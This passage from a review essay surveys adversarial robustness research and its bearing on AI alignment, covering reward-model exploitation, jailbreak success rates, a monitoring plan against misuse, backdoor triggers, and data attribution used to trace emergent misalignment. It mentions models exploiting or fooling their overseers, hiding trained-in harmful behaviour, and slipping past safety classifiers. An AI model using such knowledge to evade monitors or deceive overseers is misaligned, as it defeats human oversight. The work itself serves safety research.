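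Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, disputed the conclusion in the comments. In ordinary training from human feedback, people keep judging new outputs from the model. If the model starts exploiting the reward model, people see the bad outputs and mark them down, and developers retrain the reward model. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the kinds of output the model currently produces. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more human feedback, and larger models seem to need less of it. He also doubted that such failures would be dangerous, since they would mostly make the product worse and give companies a commercial reason to fix them.

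Adam Gleave of FAR.AI replied that the extra cost could be enormous if people had to correct most exploits one at a time. Explicit adversarial training had not made models robust, and he saw no reason why the implicit version in human feedback should do better. He also worried that if training briefly rewarded harmful behaviour, later corrections might teach the model to hide it better instead of removing it. He later wrote that he had moved towards Greenblatt's framing and mostly agreed with it in the standard case, where people keep supplying feedback on the latest model.

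The remaining dispute is mainly about models that do work people can't judge quickly or well. If human judges are slow, developers will rely on the reward model for longer, so it needs to be more robust. But if the main system can fool the judges, a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly will reproduce their errors, and making it more robust in the ℓp sense won't help. Greenblatt made this distinction at the outset.

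Even FAR.AI did not conclude that safety researchers should mostly work on robustness. It thought the area was crowded and progress was modest, and it preferred alignment methods that tolerate weak components. For instance, developers could keep a checking tool away from the system it checks, or restore an earlier version of a model once they find that the model has exploited its overseer.

### Catastrophic misuse

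Aidan O'Gara instead argued that robustness research could help prevent misuse. If future models can guide someone through building a biological weapon, their developers need them to refuse reliably, and the models of 2023 did not. O'Gara cited attacks by Zou and colleagues (2023) that succeeded in 46.9% of attempts on GPT-4 and only 2.1% on Claude 2. With a different attack, Shah and colleagues (2023) got harmful answers 42.5% of the time from GPT-4 and 61.0% from Claude 2. Claude 2 resisted nearly all of the first attacks but did worse than GPT-4 against the second, which is a good reason to distrust a low success rate from any single attack.

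O'Gara limited the argument to models that companies run on their own servers, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop its refusals. O'Gara also assumed that the most dangerous abilities would appear in those closed models first. O'Gara proposed a fairly modest share for adversarial robustness, no more than 5% or 10% of the work of safety-focused researchers.

Greenblatt (2024) responded in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, asking how a company could prevent catastrophe even if determined users can jailbreak its model. For biology, he proposed removing the relevant data from the main model's training and offering a separate biology model only to users whose identity the company has checked. Several automated monitors would then score every exchange, and staff would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban and report offenders so that nobody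 could keep testing the monitors to find a gap.

He supported this with a calculation. Suppose a weapon would take 100 dangerous queries, and the company can afford to have people read the most suspicious 0.1% of traffic. Suppose also that this catches each dangerous query with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the user at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous queries would fail by the standards of robustness research, but it is enough here. However, the 99.4% figure assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. It no longer holds if a user finds wording that reliably gets past the monitors. Greenblatt's plan relies on secrecy and bans to prevent this, and he proposed testing the plan with expert attackers who know its general design.

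O'Gara replied that the monitors are also models, so making them robust would still save money. If a subscriber paying $20 a month sends 300 queries and a person spends 15 seconds checking each, the checks would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour. A monitor that could safely dismiss 99% of queries would cut that cost by 99%. O'Gara accepted that a 5% detection rate was probably achievable but pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole system.

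Others raised cases the plan doesn't cover. One reader of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* agreed that layered defences were the best near-term answer, but asked what would happen once models exceeded human experts in dangerous fields. Human reviewers might then fail to recognise a harmful answer, and a single answer might be more useful to an attacker than a hundred are today. Greenblatt himself added a note that the plan offers nothing against misuse of open models. He seems to be right on the narrower point that a company can greatly reduce misuse of a model on its own servers without solving adversarial robustness. Better robustness would make this cheaper and less dependent on secrecy.

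### Do image classifiers teach anything about alignment?

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, gives a reason to study robustness on images in particular. They expect some AI systems to pursue goals that other AI systems specify, for example by maximising a score assigned by a model of human values. That model has to be robust to a strong optimiser. Attacks on image classifiers are the strongest available because gradient descent works so well on pixels, so they think vision gives researchers the best preview of defending against a powerful optimiser.

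They also list objections, without endorsing all of them. One is the familiar complaint about the field's focus on small perturbations. Another is that little knowledge seems to have passed between work on images and work on text. A third is that existing methods make models much less capable. The last is that two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude, in which case one's ability to resist the other would not matter.

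Alex Ray was blunter, recalling whole rooms of conference posters on ℓp attacks and defences, nearly all of them presented as helping AI safety or alignment. Ray thought nearly all of those claims were wrong. Ray also called adversarial training mainly a way to boost capabilities, since it removes errors developers can already see and leaves the ones they can't, but still saw some place for it in a large toolkit.

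The charge that adversarial training makes models more capable is wrong for images, where it lowers ordinary accuracy. For text, Hendrycks and Woodside partly agree with Ray, because training on adversarial examples written by people does seem to make language models more capable. Ray's worry about invisible errors also fits Redwood's suspicion that its classifier had learned to recognise the attacks. Defenders of the ℓp papers have mostly argued by analogy that the papers helped alignment, and neither Redwood nor Greenblatt needed a result about bounded perturbations.

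Stanislav Fort drew the most ambitious analogy in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), where he described vision as a "baby version" of alignment. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so they train a network on examples. The network agrees with them almost everywhere, but not on adversarial examples. Fort expects the same pattern when people try to convey their values to a machine. Vision is the easier problem and has well-established tests, and he thinks researchers will have to solve it on the way to alignment. He regards adversarial training as a brute-force approach that patches failures one by one and will never cover them all.

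He also offered a defence that didn't use it. His network looks at several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. When an attack built an image of a cat, for example, from a blank canvas, the result had recognisably cat-like features. Tsipras and colleagues had seen similar agreement with human perception in adversarially trained models, so this looked like a sign of real robustness.

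*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the defence was not robust when trained with Fort's code and attacked within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks, as in Fort's evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

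The defence had suffered from gradient masking. Its gradients no longer pointed towards nearby adversarial examples, so standard attacks missed them. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation, which had allowed perturbations up to ten times too large, but the corrected figures still show that most of the apparent robustness came from weak testing. The episode supports Fort's view that the problem is hard, but not his hope that researchers could make quick progress on it. Adversarial training, which he had dismissed as brute force, also did better than his alternative. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have eventually broken every defence that lacks a mathematical guarantee, with the one notable exception of adversarial training.

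### Can anyone tell whether a defence works?

Madry had helped to document this pattern. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which he wrote with Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and Wieland Brendel, showed that thirteen published defences failed against attacks designed for them, although their inventors had tried to test them against such attacks. As Zhang and colleagues wrote four years later, researchers can now break a defence by applying known techniques with enough care, without needing new ideas.

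In his 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented his field as a cautionary tale. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and still could not reliably prevent attacks such as one that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole. He showed a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy fell from 92% to 5% after he changed one character in its test code. The best work was sounder, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had levelled off since 2020.

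Carlini expected defences to be harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Success has a simple definition for images, and he could check a new defence in two days. Nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever a language model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so nobody can search for failures as efficiently. Defence might be easier for text because an attacker has fewer possible inputs than with pixels, but he doubted that anyone would know when a defence had succeeded. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples. FAR.AI's preference for fault tolerance and Greenblatt's monitoring plan both fit this advice.

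He also explained why attacks matter to people who worry about misalignment rather than misuse. If a determined adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. This is a sound reason to test models adversarially, provided the testers search well for attacks, and the history of image defences suggests that they often don't.

Two position papers developed the warning in 2025. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) argued that researchers had moved on to language models before solving much simpler problems, and that the new problems are less clearly defined. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn and colleagues) called for narrower goals that researchers can measure. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini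 and colleagues) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Some safeguards have done better, and they resemble Greenblatt's monitors more than a robust model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, though four participants in a public challenge soon afterwards still got through all eight levels. Anthropic's policy requires this kind of protection against jailbreaks before it releases sufficiently dangerous models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was that dangerous.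 The requirement concerns people who misuse the model, but a misaligned model trying to get past the same classifiers could know far more about them than any outside attacker.

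## What has tracing behaviour to training data contributed to alignment?

In 2022 the Madry Lab published a method for predicting how a model's behaviour depends on the examples in its training set. Mądry explained the lab's turn towards data in *Robust ML*, a keynote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The slides are undated but cite papers from 2023, so his explanation came after the lab had changed direction. He credited adversarial training and related methods with a lot of progress, but asked whether they were the right approach to robustness. He thought the main obstacle was "lack of proper specification".

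In a picture of a ship, for example, the weather, the time of day and the colours of the hull and flag can vary without changing the right answer. Madry doubted that anyone could write an explicit specification covering such things. He added that demanding one "goes against what we need ML for", presumably because people use machine learning for tasks they can't define.

He therefore proposed monitoring and auditing models instead of certifying them. He did not expect explanations of a model's reasoning to be enough, because a model may rely on non-robust features that mean nothing to people. He preferred to ask which training examples most affected a particular prediction, a narrower question whose answer someone can check. Researchers call this data attribution.

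### Predicting the result of training

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, answered the question by brute force. Their procedure starts with one fixed input, say a photograph of a cat, and goes as follows:

1. Draw a random subset S of the training set and train a new model on S alone.
2. Run that model on the photograph and record its output. They used the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer.
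3. Repeat this many times with different subsets.
4. Fit a linear formula, the datamodel, that predicts the output from which examples were in S:

f(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The datamodel ignores what the training images look like. Each weight wᵢ estimates how much including example i raises or lowers the margin.

Suppose the training set has only three images: A, a cat similar to the one being classified; B, a dog that resembles that cat; and C, a lorry. Training on A alone gives a margin of 2.5, on B alone −1.0, on C alone 0.5, and on A and B together 1.0. Adding B to A lowers the margin by 1.5, so B's weight is −1.5. The constant b is therefore 0.5, A's weight is 2.0 and C's is 0. For B and C together, a combination not yet tried, the datamodel predicts a margin of 0.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1.0. So the model should misclassify the cat, and retraining on B and C would test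 this.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They used the same networks for every test image. At their rate of 40,000 networks a day on an eight-GPU machine, the training would take about a week. They then removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retrained. The effects predicted by the datamodels correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Using the datamodels, they also found that for around half the test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images made the networks answer wrongly.

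A linear formula gives each example a fixed weight, so it cannot capture the effect of duplicates. If A had an exact duplicate, removing either copy would change little, but removing both would change a lot. Ilyas and colleagues fitted separate datamodels for subsets of different sizes, and each datamodel predicted some removals better than others.

### Doing it with fewer models

Training a large language model 300,000 times is infeasible. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of the retraining by approximating a neural network with a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example.

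TRAK treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. Each example's gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters most raises the output on that example, then plays the part of the example's input. A gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix. This compresses it to perhaps a few thousand numbers while nearly preserving how well any two gradients line up. The score of training example i for an input x is

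τᵢ = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(x) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients, Φ stacks those of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to example i's correct label. An example scores high if learning it also helps with x, and if the network has not already mastered it. The middle term discounts directions that many training examples share. TRAK averages these quantities over several networks, each trained on a random subset, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

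Park and colleagues also introduced a test for such estimates, the linear datamodeling score. They draw random subsets of the training data, retrain on each, and rank the subsets by the model's real output. They then rank the subsets by the sum of their examples' estimated scores. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the two rankings. In the toy case, the datamodel ranks the pair A and C first, A and B second, and B and C last. If retraining gives the same order, the score is 1, and if the top two change places, it is 0.5. Predictions ten times too large can still get a perfect score because only the order matters.

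TRAK took 100 to 1,000 times less computation than datamodels of similar accuracy, but its score on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.36 with 100 networks. Park and colleagues also tested it on a small language model, mT5. They removed the training texts that TRAK ranked highest for a set of facts, and after retraining, accuracy on those facts fell by 34%. Removing the texts that stated the facts lowered it by only 12%. The model had apparently learned many facts from texts that do not state them, perhaps by combining sources or picking up patterns of wording. Finding a document that supports a model's claim, as a search engine can, therefore doesn't show that the model learned the claim from that document.

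*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came much closer to predicting the real effect of removing data. Madry is not an author of this MIT work, though he co-wrote the paper that supplied the underlying algorithm. MAGIC goes backwards through every step of training to compute exactly how the output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight, rather than approximating this from the finished network. It fixes the random choices in training, so it describes one particular model, while a datamodel describes the average of many.

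| Method | Computation on CIFAR-10 | Agreement with real retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 300,000 training runs, shared by all test images | 0.98, pooled over images and sizes of removal |
| TRAK | 5 training runs, with many saved checkpoints | 0.33 per image, with half the data removed |
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 times the cost of one training run, for each test image | 0.96 per image, with 1% of the data removed |

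The scores in the last column come from different tests, and removing 1% of the data is an easier case than removing half. But when Ilyas and Engstrom tried the older methods on the same 1% removals, the best scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed. It also needs a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, which sometimes means changing the usual training setup.

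### Finding planted data

The lab applied datamodels to security in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, the trigger, to a small share of the training images and gives them all one label, such as "dog". The trained model then labels images with the trigger "dog" but behaves normally on other images. Many defences tried to find the planted images by looking for outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that this can't work in general, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from a natural feature. When they pasted hats onto cats in the training set, a hat became a trigger for "cat". A tennis ball already works as a trigger in the unaltered ImageNet data.

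Any defence therefore needs an assumption, and the lab's was that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength here is how much each extra training image containing it raises the model's output on other images containing it. If the assumption holds, the planted images should have large datamodel weights for one another, so the defence searches for a group of images with this property.

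The researchers tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the images (a fifth in one case) and retrained. For the most damaging attack, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 10.7% to 83.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86.2% to 84.6%. An earlier defence did one to three percentage points better in six of the eight cases, but in another it reached only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for attribution. The experiment is good evidence that attribution can find a planted cause, but it does little to justify training 100,000 networks to find one.

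In one of the attacks, half the training set still contained so many planted images that adding more made no difference, so the datamodel weights barely distinguished planted images from clean ones. Using smaller subsets solved the problem. The same kind of redundancy is a bigger problem when researchers try to trace misalignment in language models.

### Misaligned language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, brought attribution to Anthropic's language models, as a source of evidence for understanding and reducing their risks. An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

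influence of example i ≈ −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here φ measures the behaviour, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and H describes how the total loss curves as the parameters change. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC to reach models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence became more abstract in larger models but dropped almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. TRAK can be derived from the same formula with a different approximation of H. But influence functions come from statistics and EK-FAC from a 2018 paper by other researchers, so their use here is not evidence of the lab's influence.

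Other researchers have questioned how well such estimates work. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. The researchers blamed errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times to compare methods using the lab's linear datamodeling score. MAGIC scored 0.983 and EK-FAC scored 0.257.

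*Bergson* is also the clearest case of safety researchers adopting the lab's methods. This software library, mostly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, includes the first public implementation of MAGIC. The team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text that included hazardous biology, then used MAGIC to find the words that contributed most to its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

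Much recent work on misalignment concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They scored the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained, using 12 combinations of random starting point and data order for each test.

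| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores clearly carry information, since removing the same amount of data can move the result in either direction, depending on which examples are removed. But removing the worst fifth left most of the misalignment in place, because the data is so redundant that no small set of examples is responsible. The researchers found that a random 5% of the bad advice produced roughly the full effect. They also could not say what makes an example influential, beyond a moderate link with advice that was overconfident or plainly wrong. They cite TRAK but did not test it.

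Filtering works better when the data also contains good examples to keep. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) mixed bad and harmless data in equal parts, and removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced misalignment. Their method traces a concept inside the model, such as a direction in its activations that represents "evil", instead of a single answer. They also tested filtering on real chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning on the full collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then used a simple filter, which measured only how strongly each conversation activated the "evil" direction, to pick the safest 5%. Training on those gave the same 67 with an evil score of 0.8. The filter took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, versus 1,161 for influence functions.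 The paper cites the lab's datamodels as background, but its main experiments do not include any of the lab's methods.

Removing training data works best when a small number of examples cause the behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes planted false facts, such as that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each subject made a retrained model repeat these errors less often. But a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy was spread so widely through the training data that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data.

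Tracing behaviour is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples as it goes. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small language model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tried to find the outputs that had taught it this response. A simplified version of TRAK did more than four times better than chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. Both methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded outputs reduced the behaviour, so there was a real cause to find. Nautiyal's test left out TRAK's averaging over several models, so it doesn't settle how well the full method would do.

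### Scale and access

Nobody has shown that these estimates are accurate for frontier models. Grosse and colleagues produced estimates for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but checking them with the linear datamodeling score would require retraining the model hundreds of times, which is infeasible at that size. The retraining experiments by Paulo, Kowal and Nautiyal used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Accurate estimates may be harder to get for larger models because, according to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), the effect of one example is spread thinly over a vast number of parameters. The paper proposes working with the model's internal activations instead, as Kowal and colleagues do.

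A more basic problem for outside researchers is that MAGIC requires the intermediate states of the training run, and the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final one. As Quirke and colleagues note, this limits outsiders to studying their own fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tried to trace misalignment back to the original training data of four models whose developers had not published it. The researchers searched a substitute collection of a million documents, without knowing which of them the models had been trained on. A search like this can suggest what kind of text is responsible but can't identify the specific documents.

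An outsider also can't reliably compute scores on an open model and apply them to a closed one. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model worked less well for filtering another's data, and on some datasets the two models' scores were negatively correlated. Auditing closed models in the way Madry proposed therefore depends on developers doing it themselves or giving auditors access to the weights and the training data.
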